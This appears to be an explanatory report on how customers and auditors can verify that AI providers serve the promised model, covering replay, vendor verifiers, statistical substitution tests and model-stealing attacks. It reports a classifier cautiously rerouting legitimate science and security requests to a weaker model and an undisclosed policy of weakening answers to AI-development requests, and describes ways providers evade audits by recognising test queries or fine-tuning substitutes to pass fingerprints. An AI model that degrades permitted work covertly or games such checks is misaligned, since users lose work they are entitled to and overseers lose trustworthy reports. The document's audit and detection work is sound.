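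To check ordinary answers, the user needs the seed and an exact description of how the host turns it into random numbers. Karvonen and colleagues want hosts to let customers set a seed for each request and to adopt a common sampler, such as the one in vLLM. Sampling code is usually a few dozen lines long and takes little of a server's time, so a standard would burden hosts very little. Without one, a tester has to write a separate check for every host that uses its own sampler.

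They would also accept a compromise in which a host keeps its own sampler and offers the standard one as an option. That would help with honest mistakes, but a dishonest host could serve the proper model only to customers who chose that option. Customers are much better protected if they routinely set seeds on their real work, because the host then cannot tell which answers someone will replay later and would have to serve the proper model every time.

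The user also needs the complete text, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer, because the answer's tokens depend on it. Kimi K3 always reasons first, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* documents an interface that returns the reasoning with the answer. If a host withheld or summarised the reasoning, the user would be unable to replay the output even though the weights are public.

### Moonshot's tests of its hosts

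Moonshot has its own, coarser test for companies that serve its models. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends a host 4,000 requests in which the model may call a tool, such as a search function, and records whether it does. It then compares the results with those of Moonshot's official service on the same requests. The similarity score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of requests on which both services called a tool, FP the number on which only the host did, and FN the number on which only the official service did. A second score gives the share of the host's tool calls that fit the required format.

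The test involves no replay and requires only an account with the host. The evaluation toolkit described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* includes the official answers for comparison. Moonshot used the weights to produce those answers, but the test does not otherwise need them.

Karvonen and colleagues cite an early round in which some hosts reached only 61–72% similarity. This sounds alarming, but the model chooses its tokens at random, so even the official service does not reproduce its own earlier decisions. Moonshot ran it several times and set the pass mark a little below its scores. These are the results from November 2025 for two versions of the model:

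| Model | Official service, average of reruns | Pass mark | Hosts below the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | 76% | 73% | NovitaAI (72.2%), Chutes (68.1%) |
| K2 0905 | 84% | 80% | Groq (69.5%), Nebius (50.6%) |

NovitaAI fell short of the threshold by less than one percentage point, a gap too small to mean much. Chutes did much worse than its 68% suggests. With K2 Thinking, the official service called a tool on 1,958 of the 4,000 requests. A host that called one on every request would therefore score 66%, and Chutes called one on 3,657 of them.

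Low scores on the format test often have innocent explanations too. The open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang, which have no customers to overcharge, scored only 76% and 73% with K2 0905. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer who used the verifier to debug K2 recommends downloading versions of the model with corrected chat templates. A high score can also mislead. Moonshot recommends that hosts force the output to fit the format, and a host that does so should score close to 100% whatever model it runs. Groq had a perfect format score with K2 0905 but failed on similarity.

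In 2026 Moonshot released a broader set of tests, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside its Kimi K2.6 model. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company had found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. The new version keeps the tool-calling test and adds image tests, a programming test that Moonshot has not published, and long mathematics problems intended to reveal cache faults and quantization damage that do not show up in short answers. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also plans a public leaderboard and gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find errors before customers do.

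Moonshot traced many of the bad scores to wrong sampling settings, so its own service now fixes the temperature at 1.0 whenever the model reasons before answering. The verifier first checks that a host enforces the required settings. If a host enforces this one, customers can't send it temperature-zero questions in that mode, which makes exact replay harder because it then depends on shared seeds. Moonshot could solve this by also requiring hosts to support a seed setting.

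Moonshot has some power to insist on testing. Before K3's public release, only partners approved by both Moonshot and the vLLM team could test the serving software, and vLLM (2026) listed vendor verification among the final steps. Under the K3 licence, which Willison quotes, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. The clause does not mention testing, but such an agreement could require it.

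Moonshot also competes with the hosts it grades, and it grades them against its own service. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* presents the test as a way to choose between providers and, on the same page, promotes the company's own service as much better at tool calling. But Moonshot has published the testing program and half of the requests, so a host or anyone else who distrusts the official answers can run the weights and produce new ones.

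### A closed model on another company's machines

Only the developer of a closed model and those it supplies with the weights can use replay. The developer can check a cloud company that serves the model by replaying either the host's logs, which contain customers' private text, or answers bought through an ordinary account. An account that the host can't link to the developer gives better evidence. The limits of temperature-zero testing also apply here, but the developer can require seeds and a standard sampler in its contract with the host.

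Anthropic, for example, offers Claude directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. It reported that the 2025 routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI, but did not explain how it measured these shares. Replaying a random sample would be a practical way to detect an error at the Bedrock rate, since about 1,700 requests would give a 95% chance of including at least one misrouted request. At the Vertex AI rate, the same chance would require about 750,000 requests.

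A passed replay check assures the developer that the host is running its model properly. The host's customers have to rely on the developer's report of the result. That report is somewhat more trustworthy than the host's own would be, because the developer has a reason to complain if its model performs badly on the host's machines. But both companies profit from the sale, and the check cannot show that the developer gave the host the model it advertised.

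In all these cases, only a party that has the weights can use replay. A cloud company could run the replay itself if it had a usable copy of a closed model, but not if it only rented out sealed machines, even though the answers came from its data centre. An employee of the developer without access to the weights can verify no more than a customer can.

### What outsiders learn from a self-check

When a provider announces that its service passed a check, outsiders have only the word of the party being checked. Claude's users were in this position in September 2025. On September 12, Anthropic wrote in *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its status page, that it had deployed mitigations for each cause and saw no ongoing issues. In its postmortem, published by September 17, it wrote that the misrouting on Vertex AI had ended on September 16 and that the fix on Bedrock was still being rolled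 out. The numbers were small, and the earlier statement may have referred only to Anthropic's own service, so the discrepancy is not evidence of dishonesty. But customers had no way to check either account.

Such statements have some value. Anthropic had little to gain by inventing faults in its own service, so its admissions are easier to believe than the same postmortem's claim that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

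A provider could publish its replay scores, but outsiders could not recompute them. The provider would also choose the requests, the threshold and the reference copy. If it had quietly switched to 4-bit weights, it could replay its traffic against a 4-bit copy and truthfully report that the outputs matched.

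## Why replay fails for outsiders who lack the weights

Karvonen and colleagues write that their methods "cannot verify inference from providers serving closed-weights models". One of these methods, Token-DiFR, scores a token by its logit plus seeded noise, and nobody can compute the logits without the weights.

Suppose a closed provider completes the earlier sentence about the weather with "windy" and discloses the seed and the temperature. A customer can work out the noise for each candidate from the seed: −0.2 for "sunny", 0.5 for "warm" and 0.2 for "windy". "Windy" was a bad choice with the logits in the earlier example. But if the model had given "windy" a logit of 4, its total would have been 4.2, well above the other two, and it would have been the right choice. Whatever token the provider returns, some set of logits would justify it, so a customer who doesn't know the real logits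 has no grounds to object.

Activation fingerprints fail for the same reason, since the customer can't compute a second set to compare them with.

### What else the outsider cannot see

Even an outsider who obtained the weights would struggle to replay an answer, because customers of a closed service have neither the sampling seed nor the full text the model processed. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal for proving the answers of closed services, that replay needs both in addition to the weights.

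The text outsiders cannot see includes any prompt the provider adds and, for many models, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Guo and colleagues note that companies such as OpenAI hide this reasoning while charging for it.

Users of open models can avoid needing a seed by requesting answers at temperature zero. Customers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can't, because OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from their requests whenever the model reasons, and Astra has no option to turn reasoning off.

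Hidden steps also give a provider more ways to save money. Besides swapping or compressing the model, according to Song, a provider can cut the reasoning short, drop the earlier turns of a long conversation, skip some of the model's layers or reuse a stored answer to a similar question. A customer might notice if a provider did these things constantly, but Song considers each of them undetectable from the visible text if the provider does it only occasionally.

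### Two providers with the same answers

Even if providers disclosed their prompts, reasoning and seeds, a deeper problem would remain. Suppose two companies each sell a model called Heron, and both run model B under that name on the same hardware with the same settings. The first tells its customers that Heron is B, while the second promised its customers model A but has served B since launch.

Whatever question a customer asks, each possible answer is equally likely to come back from either company. That stays true if the customer chooses later questions in light of earlier answers. Any test is a rule for turning the collected answers into a verdict, so for every test

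Pr(test flags the second company) = Pr(test flags the first company)

The right-hand side is the test's false alarm rate. A test that wrongly accuses the honest company 1% of the time will also catch the dishonest one only 1% of the time, and asking more questions won't improve that. Its AUC, the measure used for Token-DiFR, is exactly 0.5. Timing the answers won't help either, since both companies do the same work.

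Both companies serve B, so their answers are the same. The second company's customers may still be losing a great deal, because A could be far better than B or could have passed safety tests that B would fail. They have never seen an answer from A, so they don't know how its answers would differ.

The same argument applies to the bill. A customer charged for 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning can't tell whether the company used 2,000 tokens or used 1,000 and doubled the count. Guo and colleagues observe that inflating the count leaves no trace in the output.

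### Anchors

To tell the two companies apart, an outsider needs a reference point tied to model A that does not depend on what the provider is doing now. In Cai and colleagues' definition of the problem, the auditor compares a service's answers with reference answers from the promised model, which the auditor gets by running that model or from a trusted provider. Anyone can do this with an open model, but for a closed model the reference point has to come from somewhere else.

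| Anchor | When it would expose the second company |
|---|---|
| Published test scores | The company really measured A, and B scores differently |
| Earlier transcripts | Somebody recorded them from A |
| A commitment to A's weights | The company must also prove that those weights produced each answer |
| A's weights | Whoever holds them can replay the answers |

Published scores are the weakest of these because a cheaper version of a model can score almost as well as the original, and a company that never served A may also have run the published tests on B.

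Earlier transcripts are useful if a provider switches models partway through. If the second company had served A for six months before changing to B, answers saved in those months could reveal the switch. But in the example it served B from the start, so its customers' records all come from B. A safety institute that tested A before the launch might have records of A's answers. Many statistical tests of a service's outputs depend on such records.

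A commitment to a set of weights does not show which model those weights belong to. If a company commits to the weights of model B on launch day but calls it model A, it can later prove, truthfully, that the committed weights produced every answer. Someone still has to establish that the committed file is the model the company described, or the one that passed the safety tests.

The anchor an outsider needs also depends on the claim being checked. A hospital that wants to know whether its model has changed since March needs only transcripts from March as its anchor, even if the company was already serving the wrong model then.

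### Repairs that do not work

Several obvious fixes would give outsiders more information from the provider without giving them an anchor.

If the provider sent its logits with each answer and disclosed the seed, the customer could add the noise to the logits and confirm that the sampler picked the right token. This would catch a faulty sampler, or a provider that changed a token afterwards. But the second company can send B's logits, and B's tokens will agree with them. Activations have the same weakness and are harder to interpret.

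Logits are more useful when the auditor also knows something about A. Cai and colleagues suggest that an auditor with full log-probabilities could work out the served model's hidden dimension, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. If a trusted source had published A's hidden dimension and B's was different, the auditor would detect the substitution. The auditor would not detect a 4-bit copy of A, because it would have the same hidden dimension.

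Publishing a hash of A's weights helps even less on its own. An outsider cannot run the model from a hash, and checking the hash requires the weights file, which would already let the outsider replay the answers directly.

The labels that providers attach to their answers are no better. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* describes two of them, the model's name and a "system fingerprint" representing the configuration of OpenAI's servers. The fingerprint can help an honest provider's customers notice when something has changed, but a dishonest provider can put whatever it likes in both fields. It could also sign them, but Song objects that a signed receipt is still a statement by the party under suspicion. A signature would at least stop the provider from later denying what it had said, which could matter in court.

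The provider could also offer to replay old answers that customers submit. This has the same flaw as a provider's report on its own servers, because the second company could replay B's answers through B and return excellent scores.

Song mentions schemes in which several parties run the same model and a referee settles any disagreement, but these work only if at least one party runs the model honestly. Customers of Claude can do something similar by comparing answers from Anthropic, Amazon and Google. A difference might reveal a fault at one of the three. Matching answers would not show that the model was the promised one, because Anthropic supplies it to the other two.

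Another option is to let customers set the seed. If a customer sends the same request twice with the same seed and gets the same answer, the provider probably did the same calculation both times. But a substitute model would be as repeatable as the advertised one, so the match is evidence of consistency, not evidence that the provider ran the advertised model. Outputs can also vary when the seed is fixed. OpenAI describes its seed setting as a best effort, and its *Advanced usage* promises only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. In a post on the company's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI's newer interface has no seed setting at all. Where seeds work, they make earlier transcripts more useful, because a changed answer is more suspicious when the randomness was fixed.

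An outsider also can't reliably check the answers by replaying them through a similar open model, because two separately trained models would normally disagree on far more tokens than a model and its own 4-bit copy. Replaying GPT-6's answers through GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, would produce many mismatches whether or not OpenAI was serving GPT-6 properly.

If a company claims to have built its own large model, but its temperature-zero answers replay almost perfectly through Llama 3.1 8B, the company is very probably serving Llama. An outsider can learn this without knowing anything about the claimed model, but only if the provider has substituted a model whose weights are public.

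### Why providers do not release more

Providers have good reasons to limit what their interfaces return. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that detailed outputs can leak part of the model.

The attack exploits the model's final layer, which converts the model's internal state at each position, a list of h numbers, into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Because the vocabulary is much larger than h, the logits can't all vary independently. The original LLaMA models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and values of h between 4,096 and 8,192.

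For example, suppose a toy model has h = 2 and four tokens, and its final layer turns the internal numbers a and b into the logits a, b, a + b and 2a − b. One prompt might give (3, 1, 4, 5) and another (1, 2, 3, 0). An observer who collects enough lists will notice that the third number is always the sum of the first two and that the fourth is always twice the first minus the second. Only two of the four numbers are independent, so h must be 2, and the pattern reveals how the final layer combines the internal numbers.

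With a real model, the attacker sends more than h random prompts and stacks the resulting logits into a matrix. The rank of this matrix, the number of independent directions in it, equals h. Rounding errors obscure the exact rank, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the data vary in each direction. In a test on the open model Pythia-1.4B, the drop came at 2,047, one short of the true figure of 2,048. The same calculation recovers the final layer's weights, but multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix.

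Commercial services did not return full lists of logits, but some reported the log-probabilities of the top few tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. By raising the bias on a few tokens at a time, an attacker could push them into the reported list and eventually reconstruct all the logits. For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models and found that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its whole final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

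The final layer is a small part of a model, and an outsider could not use it to replay inference. The leak mattered to the companies because they had kept even the size of their models secret, and because nobody knew whether a better attack would recover more of the weights.

Interfaces for the newest models return less information. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues found that OpenAI offered log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position and that Anthropic offered none. OpenAI's reference page still listed the option in 2026, but in its guide to GPT-6, OpenAI tells developers to drop log-probabilities whenever a model is reasoning. GPT-6 Astra always reasons, so its customers get none. OpenAI doesn't explain why in the guide, and the reason may have more to do with how reasoning models work than with preventing theft.

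Rich outputs also help rivals distil a model, or train another model to imitate it. A full set of probabilities gives them the probability of every possible token, rather than just the one that was sampled. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to train competing models on Claude's answers, and warns that such copies could spread advanced capabilities without the original's safeguards.

Measures against distillation can interfere with audits. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it rerouted requests that looked like distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. An auditor who asks thousands of systematic questions could look like a company collecting training data. The auditor might then test the wrong model, although Anthropic says it tells users when it reroutes their requests.

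The secrecy that helps prevent theft of a model also protects its provider from scrutiny. Cai and colleagues list limiting the information an interface returns as one way to evade an audit. An outsider cannot tell whether a company is withholding log-probabilities to protect its model or to hide that it has substituted a different one.

### What exactly was promised

Sending requests to another model is a breach only if the provider promised not to. Anthropic announced at launch that Opus 4.8 would answer requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as suspected distillation attempts. According to its early data, more than 95% of sessions with Fable 5 involved no such switch. A customer who paid for Fable 5 and got an answer from Opus 4.8 therefore received the service Anthropic had described.

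It is hard to know when a switch should happen. A separate AI system, called a classifier, made the decision, and Anthropic had set it to be cautious. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the company's warning that some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model. Silicon Canals reported that the question "What are mitochondria" was sent there. An outsider can see that this answer came with a notice, but can't check whether the classifier was working as intended. If an answer comes without a notice, the customer has to trust Anthropic that Fable 5 wrote it.

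Anthropic had a further safeguard for requests about developing advanced language models. Fable 5 still answered them, but Anthropic made the answers less effective without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that the company disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, a technical report on its abilities and risks, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to the card, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic did this because it was worried about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards.

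Researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. It admitted to WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Anthropic said flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers using its API would get an explicit reason.

People learned about the hidden safeguard because Anthropic had documented it. A random sample of about 10,000 requests would have had a 95% chance of including at least one weakened answer, but a customer could not have recognised it. It is also hard to say whether the weakened answers broke a promise, because Anthropic disclosed that they were possible in the system card but not in the announcement.

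Customers cannot reliably tell from a model's name what a provider has promised. Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with fewer restrictions on Mythos 5, which is available to selected organisations. One name can also refer to different models over time. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model called "gpt-5.6-sol". If OpenAI later sent those requests to another model, a customer who had asked only for "gpt-5.6" would have little basis for calling that a substitution.

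When a company's terms are vague, even proof of exactly which weights produced an answer can fail to show customers whether it kept its word. For example, the company may have reserved the right to use other models "when appropriate". A promise that outsiders could verify would name every model the service might use and the rule for choosing among them. Song's scheme commits the provider to its hidden prompts, number formats and sampling rule as well as its weights. The first version doesn't cover external classifiers or models that summarise the reasoning, though Song notes that a provider could publish separate commitments for those.

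### Impossible in principle, or only with today's interfaces

Many of the obstacles come from providers' choices. Providers could publish their prompts, return the reasoning, support seeds and stop redirecting model names. Outsiders could then check the sampler and notice changes sooner, and an auditor with the weights could replay answers that customers had saved. Some of these steps would expose trade secrets or make distillation easier, so providers may reasonably refuse them.

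None of these changes would let an outsider tell apart the two companies selling Heron. If an honest company serving B could equally have produced everything the outsider sees, no analysis of that evidence can show that the second company promised A.

The argument does not rule out verifying a closed model, because it assumes that the second company can supply everything an honest company would. A company that runs only B cannot supply some kinds of evidence. If it has committed to A's weights, it cannot produce a valid zero-knowledge proof that they generated B's answers. It also cannot obtain a genuine attestation from secure hardware that A is loaded without loading A. An auditor who holds a copy of A can replay the answers and find that they do not match. All three checks require the provider's cooperation, and someone must tie the promise to a particular set of weights before checking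 starts.

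## Testing a service from its outputs alone

Without the provider's help, an outsider can only send prompts and study the answers. How much this reveals depends on what the outsider can compare the answers with. Researchers call many tests "black-box" because they need only text from the service. Several of these tests also need a copy of the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use them on a closed model.

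| Answers compared with | Where the tester gets it | Possible for a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| What the model's weights produce | The tester's own copy | No |
| The service's earlier answers | The tester's records | Yes |
| The developer's own service | An ordinary account | Yes, to check resellers |
| A secret tied to the model | An auditor prepares it in advance | Yes, if the developer cooperates |

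### Identity questions and exam scores

The crudest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked several open models such questions 500 times each. At best, the models named their family and developer, and fewer than 5% of answers about size or compression were right. A provider can also use a hidden prompt to change what a model says about itself. Models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba usually claimed to be Meta's LLaMA when a hidden prompt included that claim.

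Exam scores can expose a much weaker substitute, but not a compressed copy of the right model. On MMLU, a long multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version 77.8%. A provider that keeps its temperature secret can also blame a slightly low score on it. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell the original models' text from that of 8-bit copies, but the classifiers were right only 48–52% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

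### Comparing a service with a copy of the model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy, then ask whether both sets could have come from the same source. For any two answers to a prompt, they count the positions at which the text matches. With k standing for the average count, the difference between the two sets is

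D = k(copy, copy) + k(service, service) − 2 × k(copy, service)

Suppose that two answers from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average. If an answer from the copy and one from the service also match at 12 on average, D is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match at only 9, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To find out whether a D of 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random piles many times and counts how often D between the piles is at least 6.

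The usual measure of such a test is its power, the chance that it flags a service that really is different. With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five open models, at a false alarm rate of 5%.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, where an endpoint is one model sold by one provider. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test detected this large deviation but could not identify its cause, which could have been a different model, compression or unusual sampling settings. Passing the test was also weak evidence that an endpoint used the published weights. Many services return text rather than tokens, so the audit had to compare characters,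 and in simulations this method flagged an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B only 7% of the time.

Asking the same question ten times may also alert the provider. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) avoids this by sending each prompt once. The tester generates a set of answers to the prompt with a local copy of the model, scores them along with the service's answer, and finds where the service's answer ranks. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly. This test also needs a local copy of the model, so it only works for open models.

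Both tests can mistake an honest provider's settings for a substitution. Providers choose their own temperatures, add default prompts or penalise repeated words, usually without saying so. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate these choices from part-time substitution. A change of settings makes all the answers slightly unusual, whereas a substitute that handles a few requests produces a few answers that are very unusual for the claimed model. The tester runs each answer through the model's weights and computes

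z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

Here s_t is the surprisal of the token at position t, the negative logarithm of its probability. H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance of the surprisal of tokens drawn from the model at that position. The tester picks the temperature that brings the total score closest to zero, which cancels much of the effect of the settings. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3.

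For example, suppose that every position in a 30-token answer offered the earlier choice between "sunny", "warm" and "windy", with "windy" at 5%. An honest service would write "windy" once or twice. An answer with five would score about 2.5. One with six would score about 3.3, which the tester would count as unusual.

TokenRhythm set the permitted number of unusual answers by running the models in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. It then tested 26 ordinary endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. With 200 requests per audit, no endpoint had a false alarm rate above 6.9%. It also simulated cheating by mixing in answers from other models. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, at least 69% of audits detected it in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. An audit cost less than 16 cents in requests and took a few minutes on one GPU.

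The test almost always missed one substitute, long answers from the previous Qwen release as served on the developer's own platform. It raised an alarm in at most 7% of audits, even when these answers made up a quarter of the traffic and the tester collected 400 answers. A customer who paid for the new release and sometimes got the old one would probably never find out.

TokenRhythm also adapted the two older tests to tolerate the same range of settings. Neither detected a 10% substitution in any of its main trials with short answers. Their inventors might have adapted them better, but the result shows how many substitutions a tester can miss by tolerating every reasonable way of running a model. API-TAIL needs the weights to compute each score, so it cannot be used on a closed model either.

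### Comparing a service with its own past

Customers of a closed service can save its answers and check later whether the service's answers have changed. Gao and colleagues' test can also make this comparison, using the saved answers in place of those from a trusted copy.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper method for services that report log-probabilities. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and save the log-probabilities of the likeliest candidates. Rounding makes these numbers fluctuate between requests, so they average each candidate's value over a number of requests in each of two periods. The difference between the periods is

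S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|

where a_i and b_i are the averages for candidate i and n is the number of candidates. They then shuffle the requests between the periods to see how often chance alone gives so large a value.

In their laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

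Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints and one on xAI's 14, which affected Grok 4. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

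New weights can set off such an alarm, but so can a new GPU or software version, so the customer cannot tell from the alarm alone what changed. The alarm may still be enough for the hospital that validated a system in March, since it can repeat its validation whenever the alarm goes off. Many customers cannot use the method because it needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned. GPT-6 Astra returns none, so its customers would have to save ordinary answers and use a less sensitive test.

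### Comparing a reseller with the developer

Many people buy access to closed models through resellers. Anyone who also has an account with the developer can compare the two services. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for 24 resellers' endpoints using fingerprints, patterns in the answers that differ between models. Eleven failed to match the model they advertised, and three more were suspiciously far from it. Two resellers' GPT-5 resembled GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3, and one reseller's GPT-4o mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A customer might have missed that last swap, because the two models have similar scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions (44.6% and 42.9%). Their scores are further apart on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition (14.4% and 3.3%).

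*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* presents a test called IRIS, which relies on language models being bad at making up random numbers. The tester asks for, say, eight random digits, and each model produces some sequences more often than others. In one configuration, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b began 41% of its strings with 274. The tester collects such strings from the developer's service and from a library of likely substitutes, trains a classifier on them, then sends the same request to the reseller and classifies the answers. Among 17 models on OpenRouter, the classifier identified the right one 98% of the time from 32 answers.

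IRIS also estimates how much of the traffic another model handles. The tester sets a cut-off beyond which an answer counts as odd for the advertised model, then calculates

share substituted = (f − α) / (q − α)

where f, α and q are the shares of odd answers from the reseller, the real model and the substitute. For example, if 12% of the reseller's answers are odd, compared with 2% from the real model and 52% from the substitute, the reseller is using the substitute for (12 − 2) / (52 − 2) = 20% of requests. If the tester does not know which substitute to look for, setting q to 100% gives a lower bound.

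The estimate can help distinguish a real substitution from a change of settings. In these trials, every answer came from the altered service and the tester used the lower bound:

| What differed | Estimated share substituted | Trials that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 0% |
| Slightly different temperature | 4% | 8% |
| Much higher temperature | 11% | 30% |
| Reasoning effort | 14% | 61% |
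| Temperature of zero | 30% | 60% |
| The model | 53% | 78% |

Changing the reasoning effort set off IRIS's alarm nearly as often as changing the model. The researchers emphasise the contrast between 53% and 4%, but their conclusion that IRIS does not flag honest providers for adjusting their settings is too broad. A tester should rule out differences in settings before accusing anyone.

The comparison also assumes that the developer's own service runs the advertised model. If the developer has switched models and the reseller forwards requests to the developer, the two services will match.

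### How many queries it takes

Suppose that a provider sends a random 10% of requests to another model and the tester wants a 95% chance of noticing. A tester who could recognise every substituted answer would need 29 queries, because the chance that none of them went to the substitute is 0.9^29, or just under 5%. In practice only some substituted answers look odd. If ε is the share of requests substituted and q is the chance that a substituted answer looks odd, the formula from Cankaya's random checks gives the chance of seeing at least one odd answer caused by substitution in m queries:

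P = 1 − (1 − εq)^m

When q is 50%, the tester needs 59 queries.

Honest answers sometimes look odd too. If 1% of them do, a tester who raises the alarm at the first odd answer in 59 will accuse an honest provider 45% of the time. The tester can wait for more odd answers, but then needs more queries:

| Substituted answers that look odd | Honest answers that look odd | Queries | Odd answers needed for an alarm |
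|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 29 | 1 |
| 50% | 0% | 59 | 1 |
| 50% | 1% | 130 | 4 |

The design in the last row detects the cheat 95% of the time and falsely accuses an honest provider 4% of the time.

The experiments with IRIS show a similar gap between ideal and practical tests. For a typical pair of models, 32 answers were enough to rank a service with 10% substitution above an honest one 95% of the time. But with 80 queries, the version meant for practical use, which has a fixed alarm threshold, detected 10% substitution in only 30% of trials and 30% substitution in 85%. These figures leave out 54 of the 272 pairs of models because the models in them were too hard to tell apart. Many of those pairs were close relatives, such as different sizes of Qwen3.

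The tester also needs many genuine answers for comparison. Suppose the tester wants to raise the alarm at the first odd answer in 50 queries, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The tester then has to show that fewer than one genuine answer in 1,000 looks odd, which takes about 3,000 answers from the real model, even if none of them looks odd.

A substitute model is harder to detect when it answers a smaller share of queries. If it often gives answers that the real model almost never would, cutting its share from 10% to 1% means the tester needs about 10 times as many queries. If the two models give the same answers at slightly different rates, the tester needs about 100 times as many.

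False alarms also accumulate when the tester repeats the audit. With the 130-query design, an honest provider has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a year of monthly audits, and an 89% chance in a year of weekly ones. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the yearly risk below 5% with weekly audits, the tester would have to require seven odd answers, instead of four, before raising an alarm. Each audit would then have a 65% chance of detecting the cheat instead of 95%, though a provider that kept cheating would probably be caught within three weeks.

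Hourly monitoring needs a far stricter threshold. Chauvin and colleagues' records add up to 42.8 years of hourly checks, or about 375,000 tests. At a 5% false alarm rate, they would have expected nearly 19,000 false alarms. They reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms.

### Honest variation and deliberate evasion

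These calculations assume that the tester knows how an honest service behaves. In a trial on pairs of providers serving the same open models, IRIS could tell the two apart in 14 of 15 pairs, apparently because their precision and software differed. API-TAIL was designed to tolerate variation, but it still flagged one Qwen provider, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. When TokenRhythm left out the configurations that penalise repetition, the test flagged even the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of short-answer audits.

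With an open model, the tester can at least run other configurations to see whether one explains the result, but nobody outside the company can do that with a closed model.

The calculations also assume that the provider treats test requests like any others. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises well-known benchmark questions and sends only those to the real model. Requests for random digits are just as easy to spot. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, a simple text classifier recognised all 13 undisguised requests and three of the four disguised ones. Asking for the digits inside a made-up device log got past a filter that looked for bare strings of digits, and the fingerprint survived. But a provider that can recognise any request for randomness, however worded, remains an unsolved problem. The same paper also cites GhostPrint, an attack in which a provider fine-tunes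 a weaker model to pass fingerprint tests.

The rank-based test has an advantage here because it uses ordinary questions, which are harder to single out. Its inventors had not tried it against a provider that knows how the test works. Such a provider could use the substitute only for prompts where the substitute's answers would look normal.

A provider can also mix in a small share of answers from a closely related model. Cai and colleagues tried Gao and colleagues' test on a service that drew 20% of its answers from an 8-bit copy of the right model. The test flagged this service about 5% of the time, the same rate as for a service that used only the right model.

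Old records and the developer's interface don't help detect a company that has served the wrong model since launch, like the second company selling Heron. To detect this, someone has to prepare a reference with the developer's help before the service opens.

### Secrets held by an auditor

One possible reference is a small part of the model. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that an auditor can recognise a model's log-probabilities using only the weights of its final layers.

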